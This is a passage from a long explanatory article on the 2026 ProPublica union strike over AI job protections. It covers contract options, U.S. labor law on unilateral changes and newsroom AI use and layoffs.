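Management's argument about flexibility works well against rules that forbid particular uses of AI, because a union can easily ban something its own members will want to do a few years later. Poynter (2023) quoted a local union's proposal to bar AI from all editorial work, including "the interpretation or analysis of information." If ProPublica had agreed to such a ban, its reporters could not have used AI in the diversity investigation that Schleuss later praised.

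The argument is weaker against a ban on layoffs. ProPublica could still adopt any tool and use it for any editorial purpose, as long as it kept the affected employees, perhaps in different jobs. The ban would limit management's control over staffing, which is a real drawback, but management could still change its editorial decisions.

The contract could have run for several years with an AI section that expired after one. That would have answered the objection that nobody could predict AI several years ahead. But the two sides would have had to start bargaining again almost at once, after spending more than two years on the first agreement, and staff would have had no guarantee that the protection would still exist when they needed it.

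Another option was a reopener, a clause that lets either side restart talks on one subject before the contract expires. If those talks failed and the original promise stayed in force, management would get little relief, but if the promise lapsed, the staff would have had only a weak guarantee. Unions also usually give up the right to strike while a contract is in force, so the Guild would have needed an exception or an arbitrator to have some leverage. A reopener would probably have been better than nothing for both sides, but it would mostly have postponed the dispute.

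A notice-and-bargain clause would have fit management's concern better, because a company can agree on how to handle new AI tools without predicting which ones will exist. According to Press Gazette, Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs.

AI can change a lot in sixty days, though. Bauder's story quoted an essay by Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, who wrote that the technology had become "unrecognizable" to anyone who hadn't tried it in the last few months. A newsroom might reasonably want a shorter notice period, or permission to test a tool while talks continued. Both are changes to the clause's terms that the Guild could have bargained over.

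If Olalde's account is right, the uncertainty ProPublica emphasized probably wasn't management's only reason for refusing to bargain over AI as issues arose. The details of the union's offer would matter, since a duty to talk is much less restrictive than a union veto, but the most likely explanation is that management wanted to keep the final decision about AI for itself. Employers often want that, and it can be reasonable in a newsroom, where someone has to be accountable for what gets published.

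ABC News accepted both a job guarantee and continuing talks. Its three-year contract, described in CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*, bars it from laying off current employees because of generative AI. ABC must also give notice of new AI systems, negotiate over their effects and meet with the union twice a year. Because the guarantee covers only current employees, ABC can still shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave. ABC is part of a much larger company than ProPublica and could more easily absorb a mistake, but it faced the same uncertainty about AI over a similar period.

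Both sides at ProPublica cited other contracts. Management's comparison with The Atlantic and The New Yorker has little bearing here because it concerned just cause and other non-AI issues, but management also told Sato that other NewsGuild units had accepted its remaining proposals. Olalde's comparison was more relevant. He said that Grist and CalMatters, both nonprofit newsrooms, had agreed to stronger protections than ProPublica would. The NewsGuild (2025) credited Grist's staff with winning job protections, and CalMatters agreed in 2025 that AI would not replace any employee's position.

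These examples show that a nonprofit newsroom can make such a promise, but doing so was not yet normal. Schleuss told Bauder that about one in five of the NewsGuild's American news contracts, 57 of 283, had any language about AI. The Guild's claim to have made repeated concessions on AI is difficult to assess, because Olalde did not tell Poynter what the union had given up, and a union that starts with an ambitious demand can concede a lot and still be asking for a lot.

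### What would a promise have cost?

If AI layoffs were as unlikely as Evans said, a promise not to make them should have been cheap. Suppose, hypothetically, that ProPublica saw a 5 percent chance of wanting to cut ten jobs because of AI during the contract, that each job cost $150,000 a year, and that a ban would force it to keep all ten for two years. The ban would cost $3 million if ProPublica did want to cut the jobs, but the expected cost would be 5 percent of that, or $150,000. ProPublica spent more than 300 times as much in 2025. The example shows why it is awkward to call AI layoffs unlikely and also say that ProPublica can't afford to rule them out.

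Management could reply that the average is misleading, because ProPublica would most want to replace people with AI in a year when donations had collapsed and it could least afford to keep them. The two sides might also disagree about why people were laid off. If ProPublica laid off three people to balance its budget a few months after buying new software, the union could claim that AI was the real reason, and management would have to defend itself before an arbitrator. Management's severance offer carried some of the same risk, but with less money at stake.

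A promise would also have set a precedent. DeCarava told Scott that ProPublica "sets a standard, certainly, for investigative journalism." Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, warned CJR that if contracts routinely gave journalists no say over AI, that would quickly become the standard. The potential influence on other contracts gave the NewsGuild a reason to press for more than its members at ProPublica strictly needed. It may also have given management a reason to resist, if management did not want its contract to become a model for other newsrooms.

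The same arithmetic makes the promise look less valuable to the staff. If there were a 5 percent chance of ten layoffs in a unit of 150, the average member would have about a 1 in 300 chance of losing a job to AI, which would be an odd reason to strike on its own.

But the staff did not have to accept management's estimate. At a 30 percent chance, the average member's risk would rise to 1 in 50, and higher for people whose work AI can do most easily. ProPublica said it was too soon to know how AI would affect its work, but that uncertainty was as good a reason for employees to want a guarantee as it was for management to avoid one.

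ProPublica was arguably better placed than its employees to bear the risk, for two reasons. It had more than a year's spending in reserve, while an employee who lost a job might lose most of a household's income. ProPublica would also decide whether to buy the software and cut the job, and people are usually more careful about a decision when they face the consequences.

Larger severance would have moved some of the risk to ProPublica. If it paid a laid-off copy editor an extra six months' salary, the editor would have more time to find other work. But ProPublica would recover the payment from about six months of saved wages and keep the savings after that.

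## Did ProPublica have to bargain before it published an AI policy?

In March 2026, ProPublica published its own principles for using AI while it was still negotiating with its union over the subject. The union accused ProPublica of breaking federal labor law by imposing them without bargaining. There is no public record of a ruling on that charge, and the law is unclear. News organizations have more freedom than most employers to set rules that protect their credibility, so ProPublica had a reasonable defense. That defense would have been weaker if ProPublica had used the policy to discipline anyone.

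### What the policy covered and left out

ProPublica listed five principles:

- **Accountability:** Journalists are responsible for everything ProPublica publishes, and staff must review any work done with AI.
- **Verification:** Staff treat AI output as unverified source material and check its facts independently.
- **Transparency:** ProPublica tells readers when AI plays "a meaningful role" in reporting a story.
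- **Integrity:** ProPublica does not use AI to make or alter images, audio or video in ways that could mislead people.
- **Privacy and security:** Confidential information stays in secure systems, and staff "take care" not to put confidential source documents into public AI tools.

Under "integrity," ProPublica added that AI tools "do not replace the original reporting, analysis and judgment of our journalists." This statement describes how ProPublica does journalism and is not a job guarantee, though it sounds a little like one. ProPublica could lay off half its reporters and still honor it, as long as the remaining half did the reporting. It also doesn't cover fundraisers or software developers.

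The principles do not mention layoffs, bargaining or any role for staff in choosing tools, which Olalde called "a glaring hole." They list no penalties either. ProPublica said it would update them as the technology changed.

Management told Poynter that it had sent the principles to the union's bargaining committee before publishing them and that "they offered no meaningful edits." Olalde said the union had no ability to change the policy or bargain over it. Both accounts could be true, because an employer can ask for comments on a document while keeping the final decision for itself, and a union that wants to negotiate may see little point in suggesting edits. Neither side has said publicly how long the committee had the draft or whether it asked to bargain.

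### The rule against unilateral changes

Section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act makes it illegal for an employer to refuse to bargain with its employees' union. Section 8(d) defines bargaining as meeting at reasonable times and conferring in good faith about "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." Neither section specifies what happens if an employer changes those terms on its own while still attending meetings.

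In *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz et al* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law when it changes a condition of employment that is under negotiation, even if it sincerely wants a contract. The justices reasoned that such a change frustrates bargaining much as a flat refusal to talk would. The employer in the case, a steel company, was negotiating with a newly certified union of technical employees. Without consulting the union, it gave merit raises to 20 of about 50 employees, introduced a system of automatic raises and rewrote its sick-leave plan.

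The sick-leave change shows why a union might object to a policy it mostly likes. The company cut paid sick days from ten a year to five but let employees save up more unused days. Some employees would have liked the change and others would have disliked it. The Court wrote that the company might have wasted a concession it could have traded or made the issue harder to settle.

The ProPublica Guild could make a similar argument. It wanted the contract to require human involvement and disclosure to readers. Management could have offered both in exchange for a concession, but instead adopted its own versions, which it could later withdraw. So the charge would not fail just because Olalde agreed with the principles.

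The union would still have to show that the policy changed something. ProPublica described the principles as "underlying our practices," and if reporters already checked everything an AI tool gave them, writing that down changed little. A new duty to disclose AI use or a new limit on which tools reporters could use would be easier to challenge. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer may make minor changes without bargaining but should not assume the Board will agree that a change is minor.

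If the change was big enough and concerned a subject that required bargaining, sending the union a draft was probably not sufficient. Under the same guidance, an employer in contract talks generally has to wait for an agreement or an "overall impasse," meaning that the negotiations as a whole are deadlocked. ProPublica would have had trouble showing an impasse in March, since the two sides kept bargaining and ratified a contract in July. The guidance makes exceptions for a union that prevents agreement, an economic emergency, and a regularly scheduled event such as an annual pay review, but none of these obviously fits an AI policy.

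Management's comment about the missing edits suggests another defense, that the union passed up its chance to bargain. A union can waive its right to bargain, but the Board looks for a clear and unmistakable waiver. Failing to edit a draft is weak evidence of one, particularly when the union was already making AI proposals in negotiations.

### Is AI a subject that requires bargaining?

The rule in *Katz* applies only to **mandatory subjects**, which are "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." Most other lawful topics are **permissive subjects**. Either side may raise them, but neither may refuse to sign a contract over them, and an employer can generally act on them without bargaining. An AI policy could include both kinds of subject.

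The U.S. Supreme Court gave examples of which decisions require bargaining in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). Employers don't have to bargain over choices about advertising, product design and financing, because these affect employment only indirectly. They must bargain over work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs, which are almost entirely about the relationship between employer and employee.

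By that standard, ProPublica's promise to tell readers about AI resembles a decision about product design. Its requirement that staff verify AI output looks more like a work rule, because it tells reporters how to do their jobs and could add hours to an assignment. The restriction on putting confidential documents into public tools falls between the two, because it governs employees' daily work but exists to protect sources.

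Replacing people with AI would raise a different question. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board et al* (1964). Fibreboard had its own maintenance workers at a factory in Emeryville, California. It estimated that it could save about $225,000 a year by giving the work to a contractor, told the union that negotiating a new contract would be pointless, and let the workers go. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the same work still had to be done in the same plant, the company was making no capital investment, and it wanted to save on labor costs, which unions and employers regularly negotiate about.

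Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He thought employers should not have to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control," such as investing in labor-saving machinery. Only two other justices joined his opinion, but later courts have relied on it heavily.

In *First National Maintenance*, the Court used similar reasoning. A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed its roughly 35 employees there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over that decision. For decisions that seriously affect whether people keep their jobs, it said, the law should require bargaining only when the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects of its decision, and eventually agreed with the union on severance pay.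 In a footnote, the Court declined to say how its test would apply to automation.

If ProPublica replaced three copy editors with an AI subscription, the union would compare this to *Fibreboard*, because the stories would still need editing, the subscription would require no large investment, and the purpose would be to save on salaries. ProPublica would answer that it was buying labor-saving machinery, not substituting one group of workers for another. The union's case would be strongest if the main motive was cost, because the union could offer other savings. If ProPublica wanted the software because it caught more errors, the two sides would have less to trade. No one can be sure how the Board would rule, but ProPublica would at least have to bargain over the effects, such as severance and retraining.

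The March policy didn't replace anyone, so these cases are more relevant to the contract proposals than to the charge. Stewart noted that the Board and the courts had repeatedly treated union demands to limit an employer's power to discharge people as mandatory subjects of bargaining. ProPublica therefore probably had to discuss the union's proposed no-replacement clause, though it did not have to accept it.

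### The exception for editorial integrity

A union at an insurance company would have a fairly good argument that rules on employees' use of AI require bargaining. But the Board and the courts have treated some newsroom rules differently since the 1970s.

In 1976, the Board decided that The Capital Times, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, had to bargain over the penalties for breaking its ethics code, but not over the code itself. It took the same approach in a 1977 case about the Pottstown Mercury, a paper near Philadelphia. The Mercury's publisher had posted a code of ethics in April 1974 that banned gifts and restricted second jobs, political activity and community service. The publisher was partly reacting to Watergate and wanted to "set up some goals for ourselves." But all employees had to follow the code or face discipline, and the paper refused to bargain over it.

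In *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980), the D.C. Circuit appeals court found the Board's compromise unworkable because it saw no sensible way to negotiate over a penalty without discussing the rule it enforced. The court rejected the newspaper's claim that the First Amendment exempted it from bargaining, but agreed that editorial integrity "lies at the core of publishing control." It compared a newspaper's credibility to a manufacturer's machinery, and concluded that a publisher could therefore adopt reasonable rules to protect that credibility. The Board still had to examine the Mercury's rules one by one instead of exempting the whole code.

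The NLRB set out its current test in *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987), when the case came back to it. The test presumes that a publisher must bargain over a rule with penalties. To overcome that presumption, the publisher must show that the rule protects the core purpose of its business, is narrow and clear, and applies only to the employees it needs to cover. The Mercury's code failed because it covered maintenance workers as well as reporters, reached into employees' private lives, and had some provisions that seemed to conflict. The Board did not object to a publisher merely announcing its goals in equally vague terms.

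ProPublica would have a strong argument that its principles serve its core purpose, because checking facts, protecting sources and being honest with readers are central to an investigative newsroom. In a separate opinion in the 1980 case, Judge George MacKinnon went further than the other judges and argued that a newspaper must have "untrammeled authority to set standards of workmanship." On that view, almost everything in the principles would be up to management.

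The wording is a bigger problem. A reporter might not know when AI has played "a meaningful role" in a story or which systems count as "trusted." The principles refer to "our journalists," "staff" and "we" without saying which employees each rule covers. The Guild's unit includes fundraisers, for example, and it's unclear whether the verification rule would apply to one who drafted a grant report with a chatbot. The Mercury's code had a similar but much worse flaw.

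These flaws matter only if the principles are binding rules rather than goals. ProPublica attached no penalties to them, which helps its case, but the Board also considers implied penalties. ProPublica's staff had no just-cause protection in March, so management could have fired a reporter who published an AI fabrication, but it could also have done that before it published any principles.

Judging by the published text, ProPublica probably had the right to announce most of these principles without bargaining. The union's case would have been considerably stronger if ProPublica had warned or suspended someone for breaking one. It would also be stronger for any more detailed instructions that ProPublica may have given staff internally. There is some doubt even about the published principles, because the Mercury case dealt mostly with gifts and outside activities, while the AI principles govern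 the work itself. That difference could favor management, which has a strong interest in the quality of what it publishes, or the union, because how people must do their jobs is clearly a condition of employment.

### The charge and the labor board

The NLRB docket for the union's charge, case 02-CA-384424, lists section 8(a)(5) and a standard category that covers both contract changes and unilateral changes. Only unilateral changes apply here, because ProPublica had no contract yet. The case was still open on July 9, 2026, about three weeks before the contract vote, and the signed charge was the only document listed. No later ruling, settlement or withdrawal appears to have been reported. Unions often withdraw charges once they have a contract, so the union may have withdrawn this one.

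The case is easy to confuse with another one, the NLRB's *Pro Publica, Inc* (2025). The docket shows that an individual filed that charge against ProPublica on November 13, 2025. The charge also alleges unilateral changes, but it includes claims about discipline, threats and the right to have a union representative at an investigatory interview. Nothing in the docket connects it to AI.

A charge goes first to an agency regional office, in this case the one in Manhattan. If investigators find merit in the charge and the parties don't settle, the agency's general counsel prosecutes the case before an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the five-seat Board and then to a federal appeals court. An employer may choose the D.C. Circuit, which would have been a good court for ProPublica's argument about editorial integrity because it decided the Mercury case.

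The Board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025. Two appointments that December got it "up and running again," though with a backlog, according to Leaf's *Return to Normalcy at the NLRB*. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two more nominees, including a third Republican, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The next month the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, in a case on discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

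The Board may next reconsider *Wendt*, a 2023 precedent. An employer accused of a unilateral change sometimes replies that it was only continuing a past practice. ProPublica, for instance, could say that it had always written its own editorial standards. In *Wendt*, the Board stopped employers from using that defense for discretionary changes during first-contract talks, according to the NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023).

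Crystal Carey, the general counsel since December 2025, wants the Board to reverse *Wendt* and a companion case, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). Carey argues that they "make for slower labor contracts," according to Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges*, because the parties have to bargain even over matters with a long-established practice. A reversal would give employers like ProPublica only limited help, because the Board cannot overrule *Katz*. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a past-practice defense for merit raises because the company had so much discretion over them.

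The NLRB has given employers and unions little guidance on AI. None of the memos from May 2025 through February 2026 listed in its *General Counsel Memos* has AI in its title, and the Board does not seem to have decided whether an employer must bargain over an AI policy. In 1964 Stewart wrote that if organized labor was to have a much larger say over automation, Congress would have to provide it. Unions and their allies are now asking for something like that. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and other groups, argues that workers need more power to counter employers who deploy AI.

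### Why the union called it an unfair labor practice strike

The charge was also the legal basis for the "On ULP Strike" signs that picketers carried on April 8. If the charge was valid, ProPublica could not have permanently replaced the strikers and would have had to take them back, even if that meant letting new hires go. Otherwise, they would have been economic strikers, who keep only a right to be recalled when jobs open up, which could take years.

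The union had to prove only that the AI policy contributed to the strike, not that it was the only or main reason. ProPublica could argue that members might have walked out anyway, since they had signed strike pledges and held a practice picket before the policy took effect, which the union dates to March 13. But the strike vote closed about a week after that date, and the union complained about the policy as it went on strike, which supports the union's case.

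The strikers could not know in advance whether the charge had merit. If the Guild had stayed out for two months and ProPublica had permanently replaced a data reporter, the reporter could have gotten the job back with lost pay if the Board later upheld the charge, but would have had to wait for an opening if the Board dismissed it. Management would have risked owing back pay to everyone it replaced. Even before the Board rules, then, a plausible charge can discourage an employer from replacing strikers.

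Striking over pay, layoffs and discipline as well as AI also helped the Guild. Journalists at the Santa Barbara News-Press had earlier urged readers to cancel their subscriptions. The D.C. Circuit (2012) found that their campaign "rested overwhelmingly on the employees' quest for autonomy" from the owner's editorial control, and it threw out the Board's order against the newspaper. A strike aimed only at ProPublica's editorial rules on AI might have faced a similar objection.

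### What a violation can cost

A dispute at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette shows how expensive unilateral changes can become and how long employees may wait for a remedy. In July 2020, the newspaper's owner cut its journalists' pay, raised their health care costs and made other changes on its own, according to the appeals court opinion that the company filed with the Supreme Court (PG Publishing, 2026).

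An administrative law judge ruled in January 2023, and the Board issued its decision in September 2024, according to PG Publishing's *Appendix to Application for Stay* (2025). The company also lost in a federal appeals court and appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026, more than six years after the dispute began. The company must repay "millions," according to a NewsGuild press release that Editor & Publisher ran as *Post-Gazette union-busters hit dead end at Supreme Court*.

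ProPublica did not face a bill like the Post-Gazette's, whose journalists lost money every payday, because its AI principles cut nobody's pay. If the union had won, the Board would most likely have ordered something closer to the remedy in the Mercury case. Almost thirteen years after that newspaper posted its code, the Board ordered it to withdraw the code, bargain over any new one if the union asked, remove two employees' warning letters from their files and post a notice for 60 days.

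But if ProPublica laid off employees and replaced them with AI without bargaining, and the Board decided that ProPublica should have bargained, it could owe them years of back pay. In *Fibreboard*, the Supreme Court upheld an order to restart the maintenance operation and rehire the workers with back pay.

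## How likely was AI to replace jobs at ProPublica?

ProPublica has used AI in its reporting since at least 2023, and there is no sign that it planned to replace anyone with AI. Even some strikers doubted that management wanted to replace reporters. But the union also represents copy editors, software developers and fundraisers, and AI can do more of their work than of reporters' work.

### What ProPublica used AI for

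The best-documented example began in February 2025, when Ken Schwencke, ProPublica's senior editor for data and news apps, saw a post about a database that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had released. It listed more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that Cruz considered "woke." Schwencke downloaded it and noticed some odd entries, including a project on mirror coatings for gravitational-wave detectors. In *How ProPublica Uses AI Responsibly in Its Investigations*, Ornstein described what the newsroom did next and printed part of the prompt, the written instructions journalists gave the AI model.

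They told the model to go through the grants as an investigative journalist would. For each one, it had to explain why Cruz's office might have objected, using the categories the office had assigned, such as race or gender. It also had to copy the words in the grant's description that supported the explanation. If the reason was unclear, it was supposed to leave the answer blank instead of guessing. A reporter could easily check the output by looking for the copied words in the original text.

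Two reporters, Agnel Philip and Lisa Song, wrote a story based on the results. As best they could tell, Cruz's office had flagged a $470,000 study of mint plants because the application contained the words "diversify" and "female." Staff confirmed every detail before publication and called the people and agencies they planned to name.

At three minutes per grant, a reporter would have needed 170 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to read them all. The model saved that time, but a newsroom without AI would more likely have read a sample of the grants or dropped the idea, so it's hard to say that the model did work that a reporter would otherwise have done.

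Philip, who helped write the prompt, later chaired the union's unit during the strike. Evans, who defended management's AI position in the press, contributed reporting to Ornstein's article. Philip told Ornstein that AI held "a ton of promise" for finding leads but still needed a lot of human supervision.

Ornstein described two other projects. In 2023, ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune used AI to find sexual misconduct cases in a large collection of disciplinary reports on Utah mental health professionals, and two reporters reviewed each result. For an investigation of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune used AI software to transcribe and sort hundreds of hours of poorly labeled recordings. ProPublica hosted the software itself for security.

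ProPublica was also hiring people to work on AI. ProPublica says its AI fellows help develop news applications and assist the engagement team, which gathers leads and evidence from the public. When ProPublica joined the Lenfest program, it said it would hire an engineer for two years.

Ornstein wrote that, as of March 2025, ProPublica's journalists wrote its stories, newsletters, headlines and story summaries themselves. ProPublica had chosen this practice and could change it without waiting for better technology, since AI could already write a usable headline at the time.

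### Which jobs in the unit could AI do?

Field reporters are the hardest to replace. McSwane told Scott that AI can't knock on someone's door, which is still true. Jamie Heller, the editor in chief of Business Insider, went further in TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, saying that AI does "zero" of getting people on the phone, attending events and building trust. AI voice systems can now place calls and ask follow-up questions, so her point about the phone is out of date. But a nurse deciding whether to leak hospital records would probably still want to talk to a person.

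Reporters also spend much of their time at a desk. As of late 2026, AI systems can read thousands of pages of court records, build a timeline, draft records requests and write a decent first draft of an article. They still make mistakes, and a newsroom that accuses people of wrongdoing can't tolerate many. The strikers were right that AI could not do the core of investigative reporting. But it could do a lot of the supporting work, and ProPublica might eventually need fewer reporters for each story.

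Data analysis has changed more since the grants story. In 2025 journalists had to plan each step for the model. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, can now download a database, clean it, write the code to analyze it and check the results for errors. A data reporter still has to choose the question and work out whether the records mean what they seem to. In the grants story, for example, the model could only infer why Cruz's office had flagged each grant. Reporters asked the office and got no reply.

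Software developers are in a similar position. AI agents can often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one developer could build and maintain more of ProPublica's searchable databases. The result could be fewer developers or more databases, depending on the budget and how many good ideas the newsroom has.

Copy editors are probably the journalists in the unit most exposed to replacement by AI. AI can correct grammar and style, catch inconsistent numbers, and compare a draft with the reporter's documents. It is less reliable at judging whether a sentence is fair or legally risky, but other editors and lawyers can make those judgments too. ProPublica's rule that staff must review AI work doesn't protect copy editors in particular, since the reporter or a senior editor could do the reviewing.

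Much of the audience team's writing is also easy to automate. AI can produce social media posts, headline options and newsletters in seconds. In December 2025, Business Insider started five newsletters on niche topics. AI picks the stories from its site, and an editor can change the draft before it goes out. ProPublica's engagement reporters are safer, because they have to win the trust of the people who answer their appeals for information.

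AI could likewise replace some fundraisers more easily than others. It can research prospective donors, draft bulk appeals and write the reports that foundations require, but someone asking for a million dollars will usually do better in person. Different employees may do these two kinds of work, and only those who meet donors are hard to replace.

AI could do a large share of the tasks in at least four kinds of work at ProPublica: data analysis, software development, copy editing and audience work. An employer can use AI to produce more, improve the work or cut staff, and newsrooms that adopted it earlier have done some of each.

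### What happened where AI writes articles

The Plain Dealer shows the time saved most clearly. Its "AI rewrite desk" began work in January 2026. Joshua Newman, an editor, uses a version of ChatGPT to draft stories from reporters' notes, and he and the reporter both check the result. They have found that the model is most likely to get quotations wrong. Business Report (2026) said the paper was using the model mostly for brief, simple stories from three suburban counties, which restored some local coverage.

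Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, said reporters were producing as many stories as before and had gained an extra day for work in the field, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). If stories that used to fill a five-day week now take four days, the paper could also have produced the same number with four reporters instead of five. Chris Quinn, the editor, said the goal was never to shrink the staff, but an owner who needed to save money could use the same gain to cut reporters by 20 percent. The real gain may be smaller than Atassi's estimate, since she is running the experiment.

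Fortune relies on AI to work faster. Nick Lichtenberg, its business editor, often uploads a press release or analyst's note, has AI draft an article, and edits it. *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI* (Roush, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal profile that found Lichtenberg had produced more stories in six months than any colleague had in a year. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20 percent of Fortune's web traffic.

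Fortune also laid people off in the summer of 2025. Lichtenberg told Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties* that it was hard to see a connection, because the layoffs came about three weeks after he returned to the magazine. The experiment had probably not replaced anyone by then, though managers could have been considering its potential.

Lichtenberg also recalled earlier automation at Bloomberg, where specialists used to search company announcements for earnings per share. This took them about five seconds, and software cut it to a millisecond. The specialists kept their jobs, at least at first, but moved on to checking the software's output and finding other information.

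Business Insider is a more worrying example for staff. It laid off a fifth of its employees in May 2025 as its chief executive announced plans to go "all-in on AI." That December it began publishing stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk," on subjects such as executives' deaths and the Powerball jackpot. According to *Business Insider launching AI pilot for "quick news stories"* (Roush, 2025), the AI system drafted each story from a piece of news and archive articles that staff had chosen, and an editor then reviewed the draft. The layoffs came more than six months before those stories, so the AI articles did not directly cause them.

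All three outlets mostly use AI for stories that start with a document or a reporter's notes and don't need much digging. ProPublica publishes few of those. The New York Times is a closer comparison because it does investigative work. TheWrap reported that the newspaper had an eight-person AI team helping reporters with large document collections, such as the Epstein files. The Times initially hired people to use AI in investigations. It did not let AI write articles, which Zach Seward, its editorial director of AI initiatives, called a "red line."

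It is less clear that AI frees most journalists for deeper work. Simon and Adami cited a Reuters Institute survey of British journalists in which those who used AI more often were more likely to say they did too many low-level tasks. Perhaps people with more tedious work turn to AI more, but the result doesn't support the promise management often makes.

### Did AI cause the 2026 job cuts?

On September 10, 2026, five months after the strike and six weeks after ProPublica's staff ratified their contract, the McClatchy newspaper chain laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications. *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (NewsGuild-CWA, 2026) put that at about 40 percent of the McClatchy staff the union represents. *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026), an Associated Press story, cited the same union for a figure of about 30 percent. The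 two figures must rest on different counts of the membership, since 90 people would be 40 percent of 225 members or 30 percent of 300.

Weaver (2026) reports in *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs* that the Fresno Bee cut seven reporters and an editor, almost 40 percent of its newsroom.

McClatchy did not attribute the layoffs to AI. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, told staff in a memo that Noveck quoted that the company had maintained its investment in local reporters for five years. He wrote that it had measured the results and could not keep investing where "subscriber interest does not support the investment."

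The NewsGuild-CWA accused McClatchy of putting its effort into replacing employees' work with AI, and *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) linked the layoffs to the company's AI push by their timing. McClatchy had recently given its newsrooms a tool that rewrites published articles for different audiences. A week after the layoffs, Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* reported that AI's role in the company's future was still unclear. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at The Sacramento Bee, told the magazine that AI was "clearly part of the plan," but she based this on the company's past conduct and large investments. McClatchy did not answer the magazine's questions.

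The list of lost jobs suggests that McClatchy mostly stopped doing the work instead of giving it to AI. The Miami Herald lost its only video producer and its only female photographer. Tacoma no longer has a journalist assigned to city hall. The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters, one of whom was also its only data reporter.

These were some of the jobs AI was least able to do. If McClatchy's explanation is true, it cut the jobs because too few subscribers wanted the work, so the difficulty of automating them did not protect the people who held them. AI may still have made the decision easier by letting a smaller staff publish as many articles, but there is no public evidence that it did.

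In April, the Associated Press offered buyouts to more than 120 American journalists, according to the union. *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the AP's revenue from newspapers had fallen 25 percent in four years. (This is the same Lichtenberg who drafts stories with AI.) About 40 people took buyouts, and in May the AP laid off 20 more, Newsday reported. Management said it was shifting from print toward visual journalism to suit its main customers.

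The union complained in April that the AP was choosing to "flirt with artificial intelligence" while getting rid of experienced staff. By May it was instead criticizing the AP for finding money to outsource video production to India, in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *AP News Lays Off 20 US-Based Journalists in Pivot Away From Print*.

The AP's later cuts were due to offshoring. The union said that by September the AP had moved 19 video producer jobs to India and told 10 American photo editors that they would lose their jobs. *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India* (Katz, 2026) reported that in November the AP announced plans to move eight photo editing jobs there and hire new people to do them. Some of those eight may have been among the 10. Julie Pace, the executive editor, had written that the Indian hub would enlarge the production staff and improve "speed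 and quality." A clause that banned only AI layoffs would not have helped the American workers, because the AP was replacing them with other people.

The AP also sells news and archives to OpenAI and Google, and its revenue from technology companies tripled over the same four years. The money from AI companies may have allowed it to keep some journalists.

USA Today Co. came closest to naming technology as a cause of job cuts. When it cut staff in September, a spokesperson listed "advances in technology" alongside changes in audiences and markets, but declined to say how many people had lost their jobs.

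### Why AI layoffs are hard to count

There seems to be no reliable count of American newsroom jobs lost to AI. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of cuts that news organizations announce in Britain and the United States. It shows where layoffs happen, but it omits jobs that employers quietly leave unfilled, and it can't establish why an employer cut a job. The other evidence is mostly company memos and union statements.

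Accounts of why a company cut jobs can be misleading, whether they come from the company, a union or reporters. A company that wants to look modern to investors may describe ordinary cost cutting as a move to AI, while one whose contract restricts AI layoffs has a reason to blame the budget instead. Lange said that the Sacramento Bee contract prevents AI from "directly" leading to layoffs, and that this word leaves "a lot of wiggle room." Unions have a reason to emphasize AI when they campaign for AI protections, and reporters may connect two events because one followed the other.

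Even an honest employer might not know how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a newspaper loses $1 million in revenue, lays off ten people and buys AI software. Without the software, it could have laid off no more than seven and still published every day, so AI would account for three of the layoffs. But the company could attribute all ten to the lost revenue, which came first, and the union could attribute all ten to the software, which arrived at the same time as the layoffs.

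AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work. Search engines and chatbots increasingly answer questions directly, so fewer people click through to news sites. *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, by Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that most sources of traffic had been stable for two years but search had dropped significantly. DesignRush's *Publisher Traffic Falls 33% Globally as AI Overviews Reshape Search* gave Chartbeat's breakdown by publisher size: search referrals fell 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones. Referrals from chatbots rose sharply but still made up less than 1 percent of the total.

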